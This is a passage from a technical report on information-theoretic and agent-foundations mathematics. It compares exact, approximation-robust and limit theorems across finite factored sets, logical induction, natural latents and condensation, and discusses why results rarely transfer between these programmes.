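Three of the four premises hold exactly. The error in the fourth, I(B;C|D), is about 2.9ε², while the error in the conclusion, I(C;D), is about ε. If ε is 0.01, the conclusion's error is 0.0098 bits, 34 times the premise error of 0.00029 bits. The ratio grows as ε shrinks, reaching about 350 when ε is 0.001, so no constant multiple of the premise error bounds the conclusion's error.

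The implication still has an explicit approximate version. František Matúš proved a series of inequalities, one for each whole number k:

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + ((k+3)/2)·I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + ((k−1)/2)·I(B;C|D) + (1/k)·I(B;D|C)

The last term isn't a premise, but it is at most 1/k if the variables are binary. If the total premise error is h, the conclusion's error is therefore at most (k+3)h/2 + 1/k. The best choice of k is about √(2/h), which makes the bound about √(2h) for small h. For ε = 0.01 this is 0.024 bits, about two and a half times the true error. When Kenig and Suciu write that an implication "does not relax", they mean no bound proportional to h exists. Such an implication may still be approximation-robust in this report's sense.

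They prove something similar for every implication between conditional independences that also holds for limits of entropies. The conclusion's error is at most

λh + ε·H(all the variables)

where we can make ε as small as we like by accepting a larger λ. This is better than compactness, because it requires a bound only on the total entropy and not on the number of values. The theorem gives no general formula for λ.

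Some exact results hold for every distribution but fail for limits of entropies. Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung proved one of these in 1997. If A and B are independent, and also independent given C, then

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B)

So if C and D are also independent given A and given B, then C and D are independent. A geometric counterexample to the approximate version appears in Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities*. It uses a finite grid in which each coordinate has q possible values, with arithmetic defined so that lines and parabolas make sense:

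1. C is a random line that isn't vertical.
2. A and B are points chosen independently on that line. They coincide with probability 1/q.
3. D is a random parabola that meets the line at exactly A and B, or touches it if the points coincide.

Three of the four premises again hold exactly. A and B are dependent only because they sometimes coincide and otherwise never lie on the same vertical line, so I(A;B) is log₂(q)/q bits. But a random line and a random parabola meet only about half the time, while C and D always meet, so I(C;D) is 1 − 1/q bits. With q = 1,024, the premise error is 0.0098 bits and the conclusion error is 0.999 bits. With q of about a million, the premise error is 0.00002 bits and the conclusion error is even closer to 1 bit.

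For each q, compactness guarantees some bound, but no single bound works for every q. Limiting the total entropy doesn't make Zhang and Yeung's inequality robust either. Kaced and Romashchenko fix a large q and modify the example so that I(A;B) and I(A;B|C) tend to zero while the total entropy stays bounded, but I(C;D) exceeds I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) by almost 1 bit. They warn that such inequalities could mislead people who apply them to real data.

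| Exact implication | Bound on the conclusion's error if the premises have total error h |
|---|---|
| Read off a directed diagram | h |
| Every premise mentions all n variables, or no premise conditions on anything | nh/2 |
| Any other implication that follows from Shannon's inequalities | (2ⁿ)!·h |
| The rule tested on the four-row table, with two-valued variables | about √(2h), and no multiple of h |
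| The rule tested on the line and parabola | a bound for each number of values, but none for all |
| Intersection, for strictly positive distributions | none |

### Orthogonality with a tolerance

The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets is an equivalence, and its two directions behave differently when we allow errors. Garrabrant and Mayer don't define an approximate form of orthogonality, but the short proof for directed diagrams gives a bound in one direction. Let P be any distribution on a factored set, whether or not the factors are independent under it. Let Q be the distribution that has the same probabilities for each factor but makes the factors independent, and let T = D(P‖Q). If A and B are orthogonal given C, they are independent given C under Q, so under P

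I(A;B|C) ≤ T

For example, if the factors are three bits and T = 0.02, the pair (first bit, third bit) and the pair (second bit, third bit) have at most 0.02 bits of mutual information given the third bit.

This also covers Garrabrant's calculators. Suppose a high-level model treats a yes-or-no output as an exact function of some factors, but a malfunction reverses it one time in a thousand. The malfunction adds at most 0.011 bits of error, which is the entropy left in the real output once we know the ideal one. An agent that assumes orthogonality for simplicity can therefore bound the resulting error.

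Bits are the wrong unit for some of these problems, though. In the earlier example, the agent slightly dislikes carrying an umbrella in the sun. On dry days, whether it is annoyed reveals whether it took the umbrella, so its choice and the things it cares about may share a full bit of information. Weakening the dislike doesn't change this number, because information depends on whether two outcomes differ, not on how much the difference matters.

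The converse, that independence in every distribution that respects the factorization implies orthogonality, also allows a tolerance. A finite factored set has finitely many triples of partitions A, B and C. If A and B aren't orthogonal given C, some distribution that respects the factorization makes them dependent given C, so the largest dependence over all such distributions is positive. We can define δ as the smallest of these largest dependences across all the non-orthogonal triples. If the dependence of A and B given C is below δ for every distribution that respects the factorization, A and B must be exactly orthogonal given C.

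Unfortunately, δ can be tiny. Suppose the factors are 20 bits, A is whether they are all 0, and B is whether they are all 1. Both histories contain all 20 factors, so A and B aren't orthogonal. They are dependent because they can't both be true, but whatever the biases of the bits, at least one of them is extremely unlikely, and their mutual information is at most about 10⁻¹² bits.

### Time order from imperfect data

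"X is strictly before Y" is either true or false, so it can't be false by a small amount, and compactness doesn't apply to it. We could define an approximate order by calling A nearly before B if A is within ε bits of some variable that is before B, but this definition can distinguish the two directions only when the variables differ by more than ε. For example, a forecast that is right 99% of the time about a yes-or-no event would be nearly before the event, since its errors add only 0.08 bits. The event would also be nearly before the forecast, for the same reason.

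Inferring the order from data is harder still. In the noisy channel, X is the bit sent, Y is the bit received and V is whether they are equal. Garrabrant's argument requires X and V to be orthogonal, but no finite sample can show that a dependence is exactly zero. Data can show that two variables are not orthogonal. In the earlier example, Y and V share about 0.019 bits, so they can't be orthogonal in any model whose factors are within 0.01 bits of independence.

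Non-orthogonality alone never implies a time order, because any list of dependences is compatible with a factored set that has a single factor, in which nothing is strictly before anything else. Any inference about time order therefore relies on at least one orthogonality, and data cannot confirm an orthogonality.

More data can therefore remove a correct conclusion. Suppose the channel flips 0 with probability 20% and 1 with probability 20.1%, and the sender chooses 0 with probability 60%. With 10,000 observations, a standard test at the 5% level will almost certainly find no dependence between X and V, and the argument correctly implies that X is before Y. With 7 million observations, the test detects the dependence about 90% of the time. The exact argument then implies nothing, although the channel hasn't changed.

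We could treat any dependence below, say, 0.001 bits as zero. X and V would then still count as independent. But if the sender chooses 0 between about 48% and 52% of the time, the dependence between Y and V is also below 0.001 bits, so they would count as independent too. The argument would then contradict itself, as it does when the sender chooses 0 exactly half the time.

A tolerance also makes accidental independence much more common. Garrabrant's inference needs an assumption like the one statisticians call faithfulness, that independences in the data come from structure and not from coincidences in the probabilities. Exact coincidences have probability zero when the biases are random, but near-coincidences don't. Take the two coins from the first section, with X₁ fair and the bias of X₂ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. X₁ and S, which records whether the coins differ, share less than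 0.001 bits of information when the probability that X₂ is 0 lies between about 48.1% and 51.9%, which happens in 3.7% of cases. With 100 separate pairs of coins, the chance of at least one such accident is 98%.

Even if we know that the channel flips 0 and 1 each exactly 20% of the time, and only need to find out whether X or Y was the bit sent, no fixed number of observations is always enough. Suppose the sender chooses 0 with probability p > ½. If X was sent, the outcome 01 is more common than 10, because 0 is sent more often and so gets flipped more often. If Y was sent, 10 is more common. The probabilities of 00 and 11 are the same either way, so the best method is to check whether 01 or 10 occurs more often.

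| Probability of sending 0 | Observations needed to be right 95% of the time | Accuracy with 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 330 | 99.8% |
| 51% | about 34,000 | 61% |
| 50.1% | about 3.4 million | 51% |

For any p above ½, enough data will reveal the order. But the amount needed grows without limit as p approaches ½, so no sample size works for every p. Convergence is pointwise but not uniform, as with the prices of a logical inductor.

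Garrabrant's example with a third bit also relies on conditional independence, which can be much harder to test. In his example the conditioning variable is a single bit, so we can collect many observations for each of its values. Suppose instead that Z has a billion equally likely values and we make 1,000 observations. The chance that any value of Z occurs twice is about 0.05%. Compare two situations:

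- On each observation, someone flips a fair coin and sets both X and Y to the result. X and Y then share 1 bit given Z.
- Someone fills in a table in advance, with one coin flip for each value of Z, and sets both X and Y to the entry for the observed value. Z then determines X and Y, so they are exactly independent given Z.

Unless a value of Z repeats, the observations look the same in both situations. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every possible table, it can detect the real dependence in the other situation only about 5% of the time. Doing better requires a further assumption, such as that similar values of Z give similar probabilities for X and Y.

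Garrabrant suggests that one might also infer time without using any independences. Three binary factors have only three adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over eight outcomes has seven. The distributions that a given model can produce therefore form a lower-dimensional surface inside the space of all distributions, and the shape of that surface might reveal the model. But this approach still relies on an exact condition, that the distribution lies on the surface. Data can show that a distribution is close to the surface but not that it is exactly on it, because every point on the surface has neighbours that are off it.

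## Whether the three kinds of theorem block reuse between programmes

Few results have moved between finite factored sets, logical induction and natural latents. One possible explanation is that the theorems don't fit together, because each programme proves a different kind of guarantee. The argument goes like this:

1. To reuse a theorem is to feed its conclusion into the assumptions of another theorem.
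2. An approximate conclusion can't satisfy an exact assumption.
3. A limit gives no error at any finite time, so there is nothing to insert into a bound.
4. No general method converts one kind of theorem into another.
5. Therefore, results do not carry across.

### Testing the premises

Besides using one theorem's conclusion to meet another's assumptions, researchers borrow definitions and proof methods, which have no assumptions to satisfy. Kosoy's 2017 theorem about forecasting uses logical induction's market but none of its theorems. Appel and Kosoy's method also uses a market of bettors, a device first used to prove limit theorems, and gives explicit finite-time bounds.

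An approximate conclusion usually can't satisfy an exact assumption, because showing that a quantity is below 0.01 doesn't show that it is zero. The exceptions are quantities that must be zero if they are below some threshold, such as the largest dependence between two partitions of a finite factored set under any allowed distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the assumptions of the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets in a different way. If two variables are independent for every distribution in some small region, such as those where each coin lands heads between 49% and 51% of the time, they are independent for every distribution that respects the factorization. This is because independence is a polynomial equation, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. But the independence inside the region still has to be exact.

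The conclusion of an exact theorem can be a premise of a robust one. In the earlier example with three bits, the pairs (first bit, third bit) and (second bit, third bit) are orthogonal given the third bit, so by the fundamental theorem the third bit is an exact mediator between them. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem then implies that any variable each pair determines to within 0.01 bits is determined by the third bit to within 0.02 bits.

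A limit theorem doesn't bound the error on any particular day, but its result can still be an input to another limit theorem. If the error h in the assumptions tends to zero, and a robust theorem bounds the conclusion's error by f(h), then the conclusion's error tends to zero too. An exact theorem can also use a limit if it meets the conditions of the compactness argument, which are a fixed number of values, errors that change continuously, and a set of distributions that includes its own limits. Its conclusion's error then tends to zero along with the error in its assumptions.

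It is also true that theorems of one kind can't always be converted into another. The intersection rule has no approximate version, and no program can compute, for every sentence, a time by which a logical inductor's probability will be close to its limit. However, reusing a theorem requires converting only that theorem, and many convert easily, including every independence that a directed diagram implies.

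Suppose the conclusion of one theorem becomes an assumption of another. The table shows what the two guarantee together.

| Error in the conclusion of the first theorem | If the other theorem is exact | If the other theorem is approximation-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero error | Zero error |
| Tends to zero at an unknown speed | Error tends to zero, under the conditions above | Error tends to zero |
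| At most 1/n on day n | Error tends to zero at an unknown speed, under the same conditions | An explicit bound for each day |
| Always at most 0.01 | No explicit bound | An explicit bound |

The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. Plugging a limit theorem into another theorem never yields a finite-time guarantee, and plugging a fixed error into an exact theorem yields no explicit guarantee.

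### Two logical inductors and one latent variable

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have converged on the same probabilities for their observations. Logical induction has theorems about convergence, so we can try to satisfy this assumption by making Alice and Bob two logical inductors with the same axioms.

The choice of which sentences count as observations matters because two such inductors are guaranteed to agree in the limit only about sentences that the axioms prove or disprove. If the observations are limited to those sentences, no uncertainty about them remains in the limit, so every function of the observations is constant and a latent variable has nothing to explain.

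Two inductors can agree and still be uncertain only if the observations change from day to day. *Logical Induction* proves a theorem about this case. Suppose a sequence of settled sentences looks random under every efficient test, even one that uses the market's prices, and a fraction p of the sentences are true. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p, so any two inductors' prices on such a sequence will both approach p.

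For example, suppose that on day n Alice and Bob consider three digits of π that are too far along to compute by then. Let X₁ be whether the first digit is even. Let X₂ be the same as X₁, except that it is reversed if the other two digits are both 0, which should happen 1% of the time. Alice uses X₁ as her latent variable. X₂ leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about X₁. If Alice and Bob had exactly the same probabilities, any exact mediator Bob used would leave at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about X₁.

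On any given day, an inductor's prices for the four possible outcomes may not add up to 1, so they may not form a probability distribution. Their sum tends to 1, and we can divide each price by it. A second problem is that Alice's and Bob's prices differ. If Bob thinks the reversal happens 2% of the time, then by his probabilities X₂ leaves 0.141 bits of uncertainty about X₁.

The chain breaks at this second problem, but the gap is smaller than the assumption of exact agreement suggests. The proof that a mediator determines a redund works for any single distribution, so we can use only Bob's probabilities throughout. Alice's probabilities matter only because she uses them to establish that each observation reveals her variable. We therefore need to know how much larger her redundancy errors can be under Bob's probabilities.

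A standard result about entropy answers this. Let t be the largest difference between Alice's and Bob's probabilities for any event, and suppose that Alice's variable is a function of the observations with k possible values. Its uncertainty given an observation changes by at most

g = t·log₂k + (1 + t)·H₂(t/(1 + t))

when we switch from her probabilities to his. H₂(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The main theorem then gives, by Bob's probabilities,

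H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2(ε_red + g)

where Λ_A and Λ_B are Alice's and Bob's variables. In the example, t is 0.01 and k is 2, so g is 0.091. X₁ always reveals itself, so only the redundancy error for X₂ counts. The guarantee is 0.081 + 0.091 = 0.172 bits, and the true figure is 0.141 bits if Bob uses X₂ as his latent variable.

The bound is consistent with the million-bit channel, where a disagreement of one part in a thousand can cause a loss of 1,000 bits because log₂k is a million. But if k is fixed, g tends to zero as t does. If the digits of π look random in the required sense, which nobody has proved, Alice's guarantee then tends to 0.081 bits and the chain holds in the limit.

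The theorem shows that the disagreement t tends to zero but gives no rate, and this matters most when the observations grow. Suppose the observations on day n contain n bits, and Alice's variable uses most of them. Then log₂k is roughly n, and g tends to zero only if t shrinks faster than 1/n, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. To repair the chain, somebody would have to prove a bound on how fast two logical inductors come to agree about some useful, restricted class of sentences, since no computable bound covers all sentences.

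Bayesian agents do better here. Suppose that Alice and Bob have the same list of hypotheses but different priors, and that Bob gives each hypothesis at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight Alice does. Then he gives every sequence of observations at least 2⁻ᶜ times her probability, so the divergence from her distribution to his is at most c bits, however long the sequence. This divergence is the sum of the expected divergences between their predictions for each observation. If two predictions differ by t, the divergence between them is at least 2t²/ln 2 bits. If c is 100, Alice should therefore expect their predictions to differ by more than 0.01 on fewer than 350,000 observations over all time, but those observations could come at any point.

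*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses a method that treats every program as a hypothesis about the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, but only up to a constant factor, which is set by roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Predictions based on different languages therefore converge as data accumulate. But no computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions, whereas the logical induction algorithm is computable.

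### Natural latents for strings

Wentworth and Lorell have already applied their theory to agents of this kind. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those", and the bartender brings what the customer expected. The puzzle is how they can share a category after one or two examples.

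The earlier theory concerns random variables and averages over everything the agents might observe. The new version concerns particular strings x₁, …, xₙ, one for each drink. In place of entropy it uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The two conditions become conditions on the length of descriptions:

- Λ is a mediator if, together with a separate string φᵢ for each drink, it is within ε bits of the shortest description from which a fixed computer can produce every xᵢ using only Λ and φᵢ.
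- Λ′ is a redund if, for each drink taken alone, Λ′ and some string φ′ᵢ are within ε′ bits of the shortest such description of xᵢ.

Information that several drinks share has to be in a mediator, because otherwise the description would repeat it. A redund can contain only information that every drink has. The theorem is that

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

The left-hand side is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, and the O hides a constant factor.

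The statement and the outline of the proof, which attaches copies of the redund to a diagram, carried over from the probabilistic theory, but the rules for manipulating diagrams did not. Wentworth and Lorell had to define what it means for strings to fit a diagram and prove the rules again, and most of the steps add an error of about log K(x).

Those extra errors changed the kind of guarantee. Even when ε and ε′ are both zero, the bound is a constant times log K(x), so it isn't approximation-robust in the sense of f(0) = 0. If the drinks take a million bits to describe, the logarithm is about 20 bits, which is small by comparison but never vanishes. The theorem is informative only for long strings.

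In return, the new version handles disagreement more easily. The customer and the bartender see the same strings, so whether their probabilities for the strings match doesn't matter. If they use different programming languages, a footnote suggests adding the number of bits needed to translate between them to ε, so the theorem can allow for the disagreement. The channel example causes no trouble either, because once both agents have seen a million-bit input and an identical output, a description that treats the input and output as unrelated is about a million bits too long.

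A reviewer commenting on *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* welcomed the transfer as evidence that natural latents are more than a by-product of using Bayesian diagrams, but objected that the post doesn't prove that any such strings exist. The reviewer suggested constructing them by feeding random strings φ₁, …, φₙ to a complicated program Λ that always halts, and guessed that Λ would usually be a natural latent for the outputs x₁, …, xₙ.

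The construction needs another condition, such as that every output reveals Λ. For example, xᵢ could be a long random string Λ followed by fresh random digits φᵢ. Without such a condition, Λ could contain a long table of random digits that it never uses and simply copy its input to its output. Λ would then be complicated, but the outputs would reveal nothing about it, so it wouldn't be a redund.

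One step in the post, sorting drinks into types, is still exact. The agents look for groups of strings such that each group has its own natural latent and strings from different groups are independent. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because two drinks belong together exactly when their strings aren't independent. Wentworth and Lorell say they haven't worked out what happens when strings are only nearly independent. If rum and whisky share 30 bits, a customer who ignores anything below 50 bits puts them in two categories, while a bartender who ignores anything below 20 bits puts them in one. Once the categories are fixed, a few misplaced drinks matter little, since any two drinks of the same type are enough to identify the latent.

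### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) presents a closer relative of natural latents. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions. The clerk has notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook that bears on any of a visitor's questions. The aim is to minimise the total text fetched. Facts relevant to two questions should go in a shared notebook, because otherwise the clerk fetches them twice for a visitor who asks both.

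In the probabilistic version, the answers are the observations and the notebooks are latent variables. For two observations, X₁ and X₂, there is a shared notebook Λ and a private notebook for each, N₁ and N₂. Λ and N₁ together must determine X₁, and Λ and N₂ together must determine X₂. The score for a visitor who asks about X₁ is H(Λ) + H(N₁|Λ), and the score for one who asks about both is H(Λ) + H(N₁|Λ) + H(N₂|Λ). A score can't be lower than the entropy of the answers the visitor asks for. The condensation is perfect if every score equals that entropy, and ε-approximate if every score is within ε bits of it.

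*A summary of Condensation* (2026), written during a research residency, proves theorems that convert between condensations and natural latents in both directions. Eisenstat had noted the resemblance, but according to the summary "no one has worked through the similarities between the two on a mathematical level".

A natural latent Λ gives an approximate condensation when Λ is the shared notebook and the observations themselves are the private notebooks. The score for X₁ exceeds its entropy by H(Λ|X₁), which is a redundancy error. The score for X₁ and X₂ together exceeds their joint entropy by I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂), which is the mediation error plus a term no larger than a redundancy error. If every error of Λ is at most ε, the condensation is 2ε-approximate.

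Conversely, suppose we have an ε-approximate condensation. Λ and N₁ determine X₁, so H(Λ,X₁) is at most the score for X₁, which is at most H(X₁) + ε. Therefore H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε. The same reasoning applied to the score for both observations gives I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε. So Λ is a natural latent to within ε bits.

The band that replaced the bias of Carol's coin had errors of 0.52 and 0.72 bits, so as a shared notebook it is at most 0.72 bits worse than the ideal for any visitor.

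The theories differ when there are more than two observations. An example in the summary has 36 points on a plane in four clusters, arranged in two groups of two. Points in a cluster share its centre, neighbouring clusters share a group centre, and all the points share the shape of the clusters. A variable that explains everything the points have in common must include all four cluster centres, and no single point reveals those, so no natural latent covers all the points. A condensation, however, can have a notebook for each level. In general, pooling all the notebooks that serve more than one observation gives only a weak natural latent, which can be recovered from all but one of the observations.

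Eisenstat's agreement theorem also covers more cases. If two people each have a perfect condensation, for any set of observations, the notebooks in one scheme that serve at least that whole set determine their counterparts in the other. The corresponding theorem for exact natural latents is the special case with one shared notebook. When the scores aren't perfect, some information may be in a neighbouring notebook, so Eisenstat's general theorem compares one person's notebooks with a slightly larger collection of the other's and bounds the remaining uncertainty in bits. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) calls this general version the objectivity theorem and bases its proposals for further work on it.

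According to *Condensation and Relevance*, condensation also relies on the agents agreeing about a few given variables. For two logical inductors, the chain to condensation would therefore fail at the same step as the chain to natural latents.

### Causal diagrams as factored spaces

*Factored space models*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, makes a transfer between two exact theories. It shows how to turn any of Pearl's causal diagrams into a factored space, with one factor for each variable and each combination of its parents' values. For a channel with an arrow from the bit sent, X, to the bit received, Y, the factors are the bit sent, the bit that would arrive if 0 were sent, and the bit that would arrive if 1 were sent. The history of X is the first factor alone, and the history of Y is all three, so X is strictly before Y, as the arrow indicates. In general, ancestry in the diagram becomes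 order in time, and two groups of variables are d-separated exactly when their histories are disjoint. Pearl's equivalence is then a special case of the fundamental theorem.

The translation can require many factors, since a variable with ten two-valued parents needs 1,024. It also can't always be reversed. Let Y be the mean of some numbers, and let Z be Y plus independent noise. Then Z is independent of the numbers given Y, and independent of Y given the numbers. Intersection would imply that Z is independent of Y and the numbers together, which is false. Since d-separation always obeys intersection, no diagram captures these facts, but a factored space does.

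The table sets out the transfers.

| Transfer | What crossed | Guarantee before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction to Kosoy's 2017 forecasting theorem | A proof method, the market | Limit to limit |
| Betting markets to Appel and Kosoy's bounds | A proof method | Limit to explicit rate |
| Causal diagrams to factored spaces | A theorem, as a special case | Exact to exact |
| Natural latents to Kolmogorov complexity | Definitions, a statement and the outline of its proof | Robust to an error that never quite vanishes |
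| Natural latents to condensation and back | Conclusions with their errors in bits | Robust to robust |

Some of these transfers change the kind of guarantee, and those carry over only a method, a definition or the form of a statement. No entry uses the conclusion of a limit theorem as an assumption in a robust theorem.

### Where to begin

Researchers who accept all this can still disagree about which kind of theorem to look for first.

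It makes sense to begin with exact theorems because an approximation has to approximate something. Eisenstat's work on condensation is the best example. He first found the necessary and sufficient conditions for a perfect condensation. Each notebook has to be a function of any single observation it serves, and the notebooks have to fit a diagram in which arrows run from more widely shared notebooks to less widely shared ones. His theorem about imperfect condensations then measures, in bits, how far the notebooks are from fitting this diagram, so the exact theorem showed which errors to track. Factored spaces are another example. The exact analysis shows that structural independence should not obey the intersection rule, which is also the rule that has no approximate version. The rules that structural independence shares with ordinary independence all have approximate versions whose errors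 add up.

But an exact theorem can be a poor guide to its own robust version, as Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about deterministic natural latents showed.

Those who begin with limits argue that nobody can bound the convergence rate of a process that doesn't converge. Kosoy's order of work follows this principle. The approach is strongest when it is unclear whether an object with the desired limiting property exists, as it was for logical induction. It is weakest when nobody doubts existence or when the proof gives no hint of a rate. The chain above also gives no numbers because it lacks a rate.

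The third view is that real systems satisfy no condition exactly, so a theorem that can't tolerate error doesn't yet apply to them. Wentworth and Lorell describe acting on this view in the preface to their 2025 paper. Their version from a year earlier used stochastic natural latents. They already knew that the deterministic definition gave a cleaner theory, but they cared more about "maintaining enough generality for our results to bind to reality". They now call that version mediocre, because an "ugly and confusing caveat" ran through it. They switched to the deterministic definition because of their August 2025 proof. When that proof failed, they no longer knew whether the cleaner theory was as general as the stochastic one, and Lorell's Lean proof settled the question only a year later. The main theorem still held because it didn't depend on the missing result.

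For reuse, the third view has the most support. In the table of combinations, only robust theorems accept an imperfect input and return a number. Natural latents have also been the easiest results to connect to other theories, partly because their errors are in bits and add up. Exact theorems still matter, since Eisenstat needed one to find the right errors. But the evidence suggests stating the robust version soon after the exact one, while the definitions can still change. For instance, Mayer's uniqueness theorem fixes the definition of history by exact requirements, and researchers who wanted a tolerance might have chosen different ones.

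### Other reasons for scarce reuse

Programmes with the same kind of guarantee don't borrow freely from each other, so mismatched guarantees are not the main obstacle to reuse. Natural latents and condensation both state their errors in bits, address the same question and make the same assumption about agreement, yet nobody proved the theorems connecting them until a residency. *Factored space models* uses the temperature of a gas as an example of an abstraction, as Wentworth and Lorell do, but it cites nothing on natural latents.

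A shortage of people explains this better. The *Natural Abstractions* entry in a survey of AI safety research estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic, and it lists the papers on natural latents, condensation and factored spaces together as outputs. The same few names recur. Eisenstat worked on the ideas that led to factored sets before he wrote about condensation, and Leon Lang co-wrote both the critique of Wentworth's early theorems and *Factored space models*. With so few people, two theories get connected only if somebody has a few free months. The reading is also demanding, since *Elementary Condensation* describes Eisenstat's paper as forty pages of mathematics.

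Natural latents and logical induction are separated more by the questions they ask than by the kinds of theorem they prove. Logical induction's theorems are about the prices of sentences, while natural latents need a probability distribution over observations that is still uncertain. In the chain of two inductors, we first had to find sentences on which the inductors would agree without becoming certain, and only then did the lack of a convergence rate become a problem. Garrabrant's plan to infer time from an inductor's probabilities is stuck on the case of four equally likely outcomes, and faster convergence would not help.

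There are only a handful of transfers to compare, so the evidence is thin. It is consistent with the view that logical induction gives the other programmes no finite-time numerical bounds because of the kind of guarantee it offers, and that most of the other gaps in reuse exist because there are few researchers.
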